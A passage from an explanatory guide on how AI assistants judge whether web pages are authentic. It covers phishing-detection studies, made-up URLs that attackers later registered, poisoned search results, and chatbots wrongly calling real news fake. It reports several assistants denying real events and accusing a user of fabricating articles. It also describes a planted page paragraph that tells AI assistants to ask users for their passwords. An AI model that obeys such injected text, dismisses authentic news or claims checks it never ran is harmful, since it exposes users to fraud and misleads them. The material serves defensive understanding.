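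Chiba and colleagues also measured false alarms on the 64 official domains. With the domains written normally, four of the models flagged between 0% and 1.6% of them. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, flagged between 16% and 78%, depending on the prompt. A single false-alarm rate can therefore be misleading without the prompt that produced it.

### Judging whole pages

A model that sees a page has more evidence than the domain name alone. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave models each page's address, code and screenshot. Their collection had 19,131 phishing pages from 2024, but only 243 genuine ones. The models could answer "phishing", "benign" or "uncertain".

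| Model and type of page | Judged phishing | Judged benign | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, phishing pages | 93.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1, genuine pages | 2.9% | 74.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, phishing pages | 90.5% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, genuine pages | 6.2% | 89.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-4.1 rarely judged a phishing page to be genuine, but it recognized only three-quarters of the genuine pages. It labeled most of the others "uncertain" rather than phishing. An "uncertain" answer does little harm if the assistant then checks the registration record or the company's website, but if it only tells the user to stay away, the user may miss a real notice.

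The 2.9% false-alarm rate comes from only seven false alarms, so a slightly different sample could have changed it noticeably. The genuine set also had only one page per brand, so it can't show how the models would treat the pages that cause the most trouble, such as a new product site on an unfamiliar domain.

Ji and Kim traced many of the false alarms to requests for personal data, which appear on every real login page as well as on phishing pages. Most of the phishing pages that the models missed lacked obvious signs of phishing. This suggests that the models often judged how a page behaved instead of who ran it.

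The researchers also tested two older detectors, PhishIntention and Phishpedia, which compare a page with a fixed list of known brands. Both cleared at least 97% of the genuine pages but missed more than half of the phishing pages. Language models were much better at detecting phishing but somewhat more likely to flag genuine pages.

Models are good at identifying which company a page claims to come from. Given only a screenshot, two commercial models named the right brand 93% to 95% of the time. An assistant needs to identify the company before it can check the claim, but this doesn't show that the page is authentic, because the assistant would name OpenAI just as reliably from a good copy of its login page as from the original.

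### Addresses that models make up

Assistants also supply web addresses, some of them hallucinated. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an early test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models. Netcraft asked where to log in to 50 brands, using ordinary requests such as "I lost my bookmark. Can you tell me the website to login to [brand]?" Doyle (2025) reported the results on 2 July 2025 in *AI Chatbots Are Pointing Users to Phishing Sites*.

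The models produced 131 different server names on 97 domains. Of those domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. Netcraft's headline is that the brands didn't control 34% of the 131 server names, but 34% is the share of domains they didn't control (33 of 97).

Netcraft's 34% figure is the share of domains that were wrong. Netcraft ran several rounds and counted each domain once, so if a model gave the correct address 20 times and a wrong one once, each would count as one domain. The share of wrong answers could therefore have been much lower than 34%. Netcraft also found that models did worse with smaller banks and credit unions than with global companies, probably because the training data included less about them.

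Netcraft also describes a case in which Perplexity, an AI search service, recommended a fake Wells Fargo login page hosted on Google Sites and placed it above the bank's real site. Because the page existed, testing only whether the link worked would not have caught the fake.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did a much larger study in 2026. The team ran 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. About 37% of these didn't lead anywhere.

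About half of the dead addresses had an invented page on a real domain, and another 39.5% had an invented subdomain. A stranger normally can't take over either of these, because somebody else already controls the domain. The remaining 10.8% are riskier because nobody had registered their domains, so anyone could buy one and wait for an assistant to send visitors there.

Unit 42 says that there were about 250,000 unregistered domains, but its own breakdown doesn't fit that number. The 10.8% amounts to about 87,630 addresses, which can't contain 250,000 different domains. Even the smaller figure would leave criminals with many domains to choose from.

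The study also can't show how often an ordinary user would get a made-up address. Unit 42 wrote its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the "payment gateway sandbox" of a postal service's online marketplace, which may never have had one. Unit 42 discarded answers without an address, so expressing uncertainty instead of giving an address didn't improve a model's results. Both models were small, cheap versions released in the first half of 2025.

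Attackers later registered some of the domains. On 8 March 2026, the models produced addresses on a domain that resembled a postal service's marketplace. On 31 March, somebody registered it and put up a phishing site. In another case, an attacker registered a domain 51 days after the models first produced it and used it to offer a malicious Android app.

These cases don't prove that the attackers got the names from a language model, because both models and criminals tend to combine a brand with an obvious word like "login" or "business". In one of Unit 42's examples, an attacker had registered a bank's name followed by "business" 11 months before the models generated it. Unit 42 also doesn't identify any victims who reached these sites through an assistant. But the registrations show that a made-up address can become a real phishing site within weeks, so an address that was useless when the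 assistant gave it may be dangerous by the time somebody clicks.

Language models make up fewer addresses when they answer ordinary research questions. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten commercial systems cited. They counted a link as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine had no copy of it, which was true of 3% to 13% of the links, depending on the system. The archive doesn't have every page, so some of these links may once have been real.

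Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate when working as a "deep research" agent, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of only 3.5%. Many of its dead links had worked in the past, which suggests it found them through search rather than making them up.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking links before they answered. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did less well because it kept suggesting links that the tool had already rejected.

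This is a large improvement for very little work, but the tool only shows whether a page exists. The fake Wells Fargo page would have passed the check, and so would a made-up domain once a criminal had put a site there.

### False claims in search results

An assistant's search can return both a company's real website and pages that make false claims about which website is real. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) describes a test in which a phishing site claimed to be the only reliable source on its subject and warned readers about the official site. The researchers asked Perplexity about the subject, using eight models. With every model, the answer treated the phishing site as authentic and attached a warning to the official one.

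A few sentences on an impostor page led the models to accept it as authentic and reject the real page as fake. The impostor didn't need to copy the official site's design. The models tested are now old, but the mistake doesn't depend only on a lack of knowledge, because they treated a page's description of itself as evidence of who had published it.

Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, tested the free version of Claude in late April 2026 for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. One false claim they used was that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserted while receiving medical treatment in France. *Le Point* had published no such report, and the claim came from a fake video with the magazine's logo.

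Claude said the report was real, citing a page on France[.]News-Pravda[.]com, part of a network of nearly 300 sites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin claims. It apparently didn't look for the report on *Le Point*'s own website. Not finding it there would have been a good reason not to confirm the story.

The wording of the question probably mattered. NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to spread it. It reports that Claude confirmed the *Le Point* story in response to the last two. An assistant needs to check that a report exists even when the user assumes it does, as in "What else did *Le Point* say about the deserters?"

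NewsGuard tested Claude on ten pro-Kremlin claims, and Claude repeated false information in three of its 20 answers to the neutral and leading questions. NewsGuard compares this 15% rate with its earlier audits, but with so few answers, one more or one fewer error would have changed the rate by five percentage points. Every claim was false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have had a perfect score. The audit therefore can't show how often Claude would reject a real report from *Le Point*.

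Newer models can also present things that don't exist as real. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a news story from China in which paid services published many articles online about a smart wristband that didn't exist. Several AI assistants then recommended the wristband as a top choice.

Yu and colleagues invented 540 false claims about made-up things, including products. They put six AI agents in a simulated network with its own small web. One agent promoted a false claim by sending messages and publishing articles. The other five had to decide whether to accept it, and those that did published supporting articles of their own. Most trials lasted ten rounds.

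The models accepted between 0% and 9% of the claims when simply asked about them. After the ten rounds, the average acceptance rate was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5 and 50% for GPT-5.5. Some older and smaller models accepted more than 90%.

The models were quite good at doubting unfamiliar things until they read about them. By the end, an agent might find several articles that agreed with each other but all traced back to one source. Claims about products and business were among the easiest to spread. Across one family of models, agents accepted 98% of those claims, compared with 72% of claims about mathematics. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because real new products appear all the time.

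The experiment was harsher than most conversations because the simulated web contained no page that contradicted the claim, and one agent never stopped promoting it. As in the NewsGuard audit, every claim was false, so a model that rejected every claim would have done best.

Yu and colleagues also tried several remedies on a small model that had accepted 84% of the claims. Reminding the agents to think independently and judge the evidence lowered that rate only to 80%. Adding articles that refuted the specific claim lowered it to 57%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 28%.

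## Why do assistants sometimes call authentic pages fake?

An odd domain or a login form can lead an assistant to call an authentic page fake. An assistant can also make this mistake when the address and design look normal, if the page is about something that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. The event isn't in the model's training data, and the assistant wrongly concludes that it didn't happen.

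Suppose a model's training data ends in January, and Marlow Labs launches a product called Heron in June. A user pastes in the launch page and asks whether it is real. Heron isn't in the training data because it launched later, but the model may wrongly conclude that Heron doesn't exist. The page would then have to be a hoax, a forgery or fiction, so the model looks for signs that it is fake. It will probably find some, since real launch pages also contain superlatives and suspiciously good test scores.

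The training data could not mention a June launch, whether Marlow Labs announced it or a fraudster made it up, so the missing memory has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds that the page is authentic. A missing memory does count against some claims about the past. If the page described Heron as a product with ten million users since 2022, the training data should mention it. For events from the last few months before the cutoff, a missing memory is weaker evidence, because much of what people write about an event appears later.

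Like GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 was trained on data from before its own launch. According to Anthropic, that data ran until January 2026, and the model came out in June.

Models can also misreport what they learned in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that gave October 2023 as its cutoff and denied knowing of any later events. A model's knowledge can extend past its stated cutoff, so the response "I have no record of this" may partly reflect how the model learned to talk about that cutoff.

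### The attack on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked several assistants why. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also tried Perplexity.

ChatGPT denied the attack, replying, "That didn't happen." It attributed the user's confusion to causes such as "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the attack, but Claude and Gemini did not. Perplexity said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which would have been a fair answer on its own, but it also told the user that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation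 or hypothetical scenarios.

Wired blamed ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version, and called the answers "expected behavior". The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency in deciding when to search.

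This comparison covers only one question, and by 5 January there was much more coverage to find. Still, it shows that an old training cutoff did not rule out a correct answer. Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every question. An automated system decides when to search, and the companies don't disclose how. It may skip a search even when the training data isn't enough.

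In another explanation, Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used fewer computing resources on it, which could have produced an answer based on old data. If so, the fraud flag helped cause the false denial.

Even with the cutoff and no search, ChatGPT could have answered that its training data ended in September 2024 and that it hadn't checked the news, instead of writing "That didn't happen".

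### Authentic material that models called fake

After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, a user showed Perplexity's bot on X an official White House statement about his death. Primetimer reports that the bot replied that the statement "appears to be a fabricated White House graphic and quote". Its reason was that neither the White House nor any reliable outlet had credibly confirmed the death. This was circular, because the statement was the White House's confirmation.

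CBS News found that Grok had called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax" and had claimed in a dozen posts that Kirk was still alive the day after the shooting. The knowledge cutoff may not fully explain these errors. S. Shyam Sundar, a Penn State professor, told CBS that a chatbot might pick up on doubts about a death if enough people expressed them online. Perplexity removed its bot from X and said the bot lacked improvements the company had made to its other products.

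In November 2025, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince an early version of Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, according to his account reprinted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. When he showed it recent articles and pictures, it insisted that they were all fake and accused him of generating them with AI. It also listed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries.

Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. With search on, the model looked up the date and accepted it. This is one anecdote about a pre-release model, possibly with an outdated system prompt, but it shows that a list of suspicious details can be weak evidence that a page is fake. The model had decided the pages were fake because of the date, and then found faults in pages that had nothing wrong with them.

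Access to search doesn't always remove the doubt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes from the reasoning that Gemini 3 displayed before its answers. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it described the search results, dated 2026, as looking like "alternate reality or satire". One source it found suspicious was SpaceForce.mil. Only the US military can use .mil addresses, so the address was very strong evidence of who had published the page, but the model gave more weight to the unexpected date.

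While reasoning about another question, Gemini treated OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a real model, as speculation about the future. According to the blog post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually, so most of the doubt only wasted time. The examples come from one user, who chose them to illustrate a problem.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Some true stories about AI companies sound made up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government applied export controls to both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

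Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, has reliable knowledge only up to the end of May 2026, so Anthropic put a notice about the suspension in the model's system prompt. The notice gives the dates, states that it is Claude's only source of information about these events, and instructs Claude to confirm them if asked. It includes the words "it doesn't deny the suspension happened". Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted the notice on 9 August, thought it was meant to prevent wrong answers. The wording suggests that Anthropic had seen Claude deny the suspension or expected it to, but doesn't prove that Claude ever did.

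In the 9 November version of the prompt, which appears in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about other recent events that it can't check without search. This general rule alone would not have let Claude confirm a major event in Anthropic's own history, which is probably why the company added the notice.

A notice like this needs regular updates. The version of 30 October listed Fable 5.1 among the newest models, and ten days later Anthropic had to change that to Fable 5.2. The prompt is also written for Anthropic's own apps, so a company that builds a product on the same model may need to supply these facts itself.

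The prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude may leave out instructions that affect whether Claude searches the web. Willison quotes Claude as describing further blocks of instructions, including guidelines for web search, that are not in the published prompt. Claude's own description is the only evidence for them.

In another mistake involving Fable, an assistant took the name to mean something more familiar. In early July, the linguist Mark Liberman saw a note in the Claude app that Fable 5 was unavailable and asked when that would change. Claude Sonnet 5 answered about the video game Fable. Liberman points out that Google News was then listing hundreds of stories about Anthropic's Fable 5 and none about the game (*Conversational common ground*, 2026). A more specific question got a relevant answer.

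Claude misread a name here rather than denying an event. A reader of Liberman's blog suggested that the app had displayed the note without passing it to the model, which is plausible but only a guess. If a user showed Claude a real Anthropic page about Fable 5, the same confusion could lead it to call the page fake, because an AI company would seem to be announcing a game.

### What might add to the doubt

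The knowledge cutoff explains why a model has no information about a recent event, but not why some models deny the event while others decline to answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on events from before and after their cutoffs. For the later events, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the time, and the small model Gemma 3 4B only 13%. The paper attributes the difference to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to respond. Declining to answer is not the same as calling an authentic page fake, but the gap between the two models suggests that developers have a good deal of influence over how a model handles missing knowledge.

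Unfamiliar names and surprising news probably make assistants more likely to call a page fake. Both appeared in Gemini's displayed reasoning, although nobody tested whether it would have accepted less surprising news from the same month. Surprise is a poor guide because a lot of real news was improbable beforehand. In May 2026, few people would have predicted that a government order would take an AI model offline three days after its launch. A better question is whether somebody would be likely to publish this page at this address if the event hadn't happened.

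The evidence about warnings against misinformation is better. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked models to play US adults and rate how believable claims about recent events were on a scale from 1 to 7. Some prompts first described persuasion techniques common in false claims, such as appeals to fear or authority.

With this briefing, Gemini 2.5 Flash trusted true claims less, and its average rating for them fell from 5.26 to 4.82. Its rating for false claims did not fall. When the researchers added a reminder that a persuasion technique doesn't make a claim false, the model rated true claims higher and false ones lower than it had with no briefing. GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder.

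The experiment changed the models' prompt rather than their training, and only one of the two models got worse. The result makes it more plausible that training against misinformation can lead a model to reject real news, but it doesn't show that this has happened.

A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested that Gemini's disbelief could be a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. Such attacks often depend on the model believing an odd story about its situation. The commenter offered no evidence, and Google hasn't confirmed the explanation.

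### How often does it happen?

Nobody knows how often current assistants reject authentic recent pages, because few controlled studies have tested anything close to this.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) is the most relevant recent study. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and several open-weight models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for or a company's quarterly revenue. The models were given a claim with either the old or the new fact and asked whether it was accurate. Without search, they were right 46% to 58% of the time, about the same as guessing. With search, they were right 77% to 97.5% of the time.

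These percentages combine two mistakes, accepting the old fact and rejecting the new one, and only the second resembles a false alarm. The paper lists "wrong rejection" as a type of failure but doesn't define it, so its counts can't establish the false-alarm rate.

The study also shows that an assistant can search and still give an outdated answer. In August 2026, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and cited an old article on PayPal's own website. An assistant that worked like this could easily reject a genuine PayPal page that named Lores.

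A model can make far fewer errors when it is given the right page directly. In a test with 50 claims about athletes' former clubs, Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated club 14 times when it had to find the right page among search results, but never when the researchers put the page in the prompt. The smaller Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 errors to 8.

Walters and colleagues also looked at the internal calculations of three models that were given the current page and still answered with the old club. The page had raised the new club's score but hadn't lowered the old club's score enough. But their prompts also stated the old club as a fact, so the page contradicted another part of the prompt as well as the model's memory.

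The closest thing to a direct count of these errors is from 2023. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports that ChatGPT judged four of 20 true headlines to be false, was unsure about 13, and got only three right. It correctly rejected 18 of 20 false headlines. The 20% false-alarm rate is based on only 20 headlines, so it is uncertain even for that version of ChatGPT and is weak evidence about today's models.

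*A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT*, from the same year, found the opposite tendency in an early OpenAI model, which was more lenient than human fact-checkers towards news from after its cutoff. A gap in a model's knowledge can therefore lead it to accept false content as well as to reject authentic content.

### People make the mistake too

Two days after Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, people were sharing a screenshot of what looked like a company blog post saying that the leak was an April Fools' prank and the code an elaborate fake. Thompson (2026) checked the claim for the fact-checking site Lead Stories in *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code*. Anthropic told the site that the leak was real and resulted from human error. The company had also asked GitHub to remove copies of the code, which would be odd if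 the leak were a prank.

Anyone who believed the screenshot mistook a fake post for an authentic one, and so rejected a real event. They made this mistake without having a knowledge cutoff. The timing was right for a prank, and the fake post answered the obvious objection by claiming that Anthropic had made the files realistic on purpose. Believers could then take every convincing detail in the code as further proof of the joke.

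People may be prone to this kind of doubt. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research that found people were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news.

### Why some doubt is right

An assistant that accepted every surprising claim would also have made mistakes about Caracas. The capture was real, but EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) found that some of the widely shared pictures of it came from Google's AI tools. An assistant could have correctly called a picture fake and then wrongly concluded that the capture was fake too.

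The chatbots that denied real news about Charlie Kirk also accepted false claims. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok named the wrong person as the suspect, and Google's AI summary wrongly identified a man who had asked Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for. A more sceptical assistant would have been much better for the people who were misidentified.

Fraudsters and propagandists publish pages for assistants to find. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* describes a 2024 test in which NewsGuard tried false stories from a network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets on ten chatbots. If developers dealt with false alarms by training models to trust whatever they retrieve, such networks would benefit.

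Even a message that claims to be from the model's own developer can be fake. The Opus 5 system prompt warns Claude to be careful with text in a user's message that claims to be from Anthropic. A user could paste a notice about a second suspension, in the same style as the real one, and Claude couldn't tell from the wording whether Anthropic wrote it.

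## What should an assistant say and do about a doubtful page?

Most people who ask whether a page is real want to do something with it, and an assistant can often help them do it safely even if it can't tell who published the page.

### A procedure for answering

1. Work out what the user needs. They may want to read the page, cite it, log in, pay or install something. If they don't say, the page often gives a hint, since most people who open a login form are about to log in.
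2. Run the checks that the available tools allow, starting with the registrable domain. With web access, the assistant can look for a link from the company's known site, and then at the registration record if there is no link. It can stop once no remaining check could change its advice.
3. Say what it checked and what it found, including any checks that failed. "I couldn't open the page" is a different finding from "the page doesn't exist", and an assistant that only recognized the address shouldn't imply that it read the page.
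4. Give a conclusion as strong as the evidence. "This is Marlow's page", "this is probably Marlow's page" and "I can't tell" can all be good answers.
5. Offer a safe next step, usually a way to reach the organization that doesn't depend on the doubtful page.

The user doesn't need to see all of this. If someone asks what Marlow Labs charges and the price list is on the company's main domain, the assistant can just give the price and link to the list.

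A good way to reach the organization is one the user has used before, such as a bookmark, an installed app or the phone number on a bank card. Searching for the company's name is riskier because an impostor may have bought the top result. The assistant can supply the web address if it knows the address well or has just confirmed it. If it is guessing, it should say so or leave the address out, since a hallucinated address could lead to a fraudster's site.

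Opening a link to check a page can also have side effects. A link in an email may contain a code that resets a password or tells the sender that somebody opened the message. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, lists web requests that contain sensitive user data among the side effects a model should minimize (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user asks about a tax credit and gives their income and Social Security number. The model finds a page that promises instant verification through a link containing both numbers. According to the Spec, the model should not open the link and should look for official tax resources instead. An assistant judging a page can usually look up the domain without opening the full link.

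### How sure does the assistant need to be?

Let *p* be the probability that the page is authentic, C the cost of a false clearance and D the cost of a false alarm. Treating the page as authentic does harm only if it is an impostor, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Treating it as an impostor does harm only if it is authentic, which gives an expected cost of p × D. The assistant should treat the page as authentic when the first cost is lower than the second:

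(1 − p) × C < p × D

C < p × (C + D)

p > C / (C + D)

The threshold depends only on how bad trusting an impostor page is relative to avoiding a genuine one. If entering a password on an impostor page is 50 times as bad as avoiding a genuine one, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%. If the user only wants to read the page and the ratio is 2 to 1, the threshold is 2/3, or about 67%. The ratios in this table are all assumptions, chosen to show how the threshold changes.

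| What the user is about to do | Assumed ratio of C to D | Threshold | Safe next step if the page falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2 to 1 | 67% | Describe the text as coming from "a page with Marlow's name on it" |
| Cite | 5 to 1 | 83% | Find the same statement on the company's known site |
| Pay | 20 to 1 | 95% | Start the payment from the company's known site |
| Log in | 50 to 1 | 98% | Open the app or type an address the user already knows |
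| Install | 100 to 1 | 99% | Find the download through the company's known site |

Equivalently, the odds that the page is authentic must be better than C to D. The earlier example, in which Marlow's site linked to a nine-day-old domain, gave odds of about 8.3 to 1. On these assumptions, those odds are enough to read or cite the page, but not to pay, log in or install anything.

A page that falls below the threshold may still be authentic. If a page has an 89% chance of being authentic, the assistant should say that it is probably authentic but still advise the user to log in some other way. If the assistant called every page at that level fake, it would be wrong about most of them.

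The harm from a mistake also varies between users. A stolen password does less damage if the account also requires a code from the user's phone, and more if the user has the same password at their bank. False alarms can be harmful too. Suppose the page warns that a stranger has got into the user's account, and ignoring a genuine warning would be ten times as bad as avoiding an ordinary login page. The ratio then falls from 50:1 to 50:10, and the threshold from 98% to 83%.

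Besides trusting or rejecting a page, the assistant can often recommend reaching the company another way. If the inconvenience to the user counts as a loss of 0.1, on the scale where C is 50 and D is 1, this third option has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability that the page is authentic is between 10% and 99.8%. For the login page, at 89%, the expected loss is 5.5 from trusting it and 0.89 from rejecting it.

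An assistant probably can't distinguish a 97% chance that a page is genuine from a 99% chance on this sort of evidence. For logins, payments and downloads, it rarely has to. In nearly every doubtful case, it can recommend that the user go to the organization's main site by a known route, which takes only a few extra seconds if the page was genuine. This is less worthwhile for someone who only wants a release date, and it isn't possible when the main site has no equivalent page, as with a private invitation.

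### Five example conversations

These examples all involve Marlow Labs.

#### An assistant without web access

A user has received an email asking them to update their payment card at marlow-accounts.example, and asks whether the page is real. The assistant can't open web pages. A poor answer would be "I checked the link, and it isn't an official Marlow Labs site. This is a phishing scam." The assistant checked nothing, and Marlow may well own the domain. "I can't browse the internet, so I can't help" would be more honest, but it wastes what the assistant can learn from the address. A better answer would be:

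> I can't open web pages in this chat, so I'm going by the address alone. The page is on marlow-accounts.example. Marlow's main site is marlowlabs.example, and I don't know whether the company also owns the other domain. I advise against entering your card details through the email. You can check by going to marlowlabs.example yourself, signing in, and seeing whether your account asks for a new card.

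The user can follow this advice whether or not the email is genuine. If Marlow really needs a new card, the account page should show a request for one.

#### A clear impostor

A user who wants Marlow's coding tool has found a page at marlowlabs.example.get-setup.example, which tells visitors to paste a command into their computer. The assistant has web access and finds Marlow's own installation page, which gives a different command. It also sees that the command on the page the user found downloads a file from a third, unrelated domain.

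An overcautious answer would be "This page has some characteristics that may warrant caution. I'd recommend verifying its authenticity before proceeding." The user asked because they didn't know how to verify it, and they may already have copied the command. The warning should come first:

> I recommend not running that command, because the page is almost certainly an impostor. Its address starts with Marlow's name, but the domain is get-setup.example, and the command downloads a file from a site that Marlow's own instructions don't use. The real instructions are at marlowlabs.example/install. If you've already run it, I recommend disconnecting the computer from the internet and changing your important passwords from another device.

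The answer gives two reasons, which are enough. The domain's age and certificate would make it longer without changing what the user should do.

#### An authentic page about an unknown product

In this example, the user asks for a summary of marlowlabs.example/news/heron and adds, "Is this real?" As before, Heron came out in June, after the model's training data ends. A poor answer would be "Marlow Labs has no product called Heron. This appears to be a fan-made concept or a hoax." With web access, the assistant could instead write:

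> Yes, this is Marlow's own announcement. It's in the news section of the company's main site, and the home page links to it. Heron is a tool for transcribing meetings, and it costs $12 a month. Marlow claims Heron makes half as many errors as its competitors, but I haven't found an independent test.

The assistant doesn't need to mention that it had never heard of Heron, because the evidence is enough on its own to establish who published the page. It also treats its doubt about the error rate as a separate question.

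An assistant without web access could still point out that the address is on Marlow's domain and that it wouldn't expect to know about a June launch. It couldn't confirm that the page exists or that the pasted details match it.

#### Pasted text without an address

Another user pastes three paragraphs headed "Changes to your free plan" and asks whether Marlow really sent them. The assistant searches and finds the first two paragraphs, word for word, in a notice on Marlow's site. The third paragraph, which asks customers to confirm their password by replying, isn't in that notice, so the assistant would be wrong to answer, "Yes, this is a genuine notice that Marlow published on 3 November."

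> Only the first two paragraphs are in the notice on Marlow's site, dated 3 November. The third, which asks for your password, isn't there, and I'd treat it as a scam. I wouldn't reply to the message. If you need to quote the changes, I'd use the version on Marlow's site. Where did you get this text?

The question at the end is worth asking because the answer could reveal a sender or an address, which the text lacks. If the search had found nothing, the assistant should have said that it couldn't tell who wrote the text, because Marlow might have sent the notice only to customers.

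#### A page about the assistant's own developer

Now suppose that Marlow Labs also developed the assistant. A user shows it a page at status.marlowlabs.example, which reports that a fault exposed some customers' conversations. A paragraph near the end claims to be an official update to the instructions for Marlow's AI assistants and tells them to ask each user for a password "to confirm whether the account was affected".

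The assistant could go wrong by defending its maker. "This is false. Marlow takes privacy very seriously and would have told me about an incident like this" has no evidence behind it, and developers don't brief their models on every incident. It could also go wrong by deciding that the page must be authentic because of its address, and then asking for the password. A better answer would be:

> The report of the fault appears to be real. It's on Marlow's status site, and two newspapers quote a company spokesperson confirming it. Marlow made me, so you may want to read the newspapers' coverage yourself. One paragraph on the page tells AI assistants to ask you for your password. Somebody may have tampered with that part. I won't ask for your password, and you shouldn't give it to anyone who asks because of this page.

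The assistant mentions its connection to Marlow because the user may not know about it, and it gives evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant's loyalty. It should be no quicker to accept a flattering page as authentic than an embarrassing one. It also shouldn't try to look impartial by accepting an accusation against Marlow on less evidence than it would want for one against a competitor.

The assistant can also refuse to follow the suspicious paragraph without deciding who wrote it. Even if a Marlow employee wrote it, Marlow doesn't give its models instructions through public web pages. An authentic page can be good evidence about the company's prices or outages and still have no authority over the model.

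### What the developers' published rules say

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and that the company has reorganized the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant that claims to have opened a page when it hasn't is not being truthful about what it does.

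OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an earlier revision, from 18 August 2026, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". False and unsupported premises need different treatment here. If a user asks how to cancel Heron, and the model has never heard of it, the premise that Heron exists is unsupported until the model checks. Treating that premise as false would repeat the mistake that ChatGPT made about Caracas.

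The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has the most detailed rules on untrusted content. It ranks instructions by their source. The Spec's own fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI at the system level, from the developer who built the application, and from the user. Quoted text, attached files and tool results, including web pages, have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The Spec now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main kinds of risk.

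Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, only OpenAI can give system-level instructions, through the Spec and its detailed policies or through a system message. A web page that announces new rules for ChatGPT therefore doesn't change ChatGPT's rules, whoever published it. This applies even to the Spec's own website, because the Spec requires a model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier, later or alternative ones. A model that found a newer Spec online could describe it to a user but shouldn't obey it.

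Pages that the user wants the model to follow are an exception. For example, someone may ask a coding agent to install a program using the instructions on the maker's site. OpenAI says a model may then treat what a tool returns as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The page's authenticity is crucial in such cases because a user who tells the agent to follow Marlow's instructions hasn't agreed to let it follow an impostor's copy of them, and the agent may run the command before the user has seen the address.

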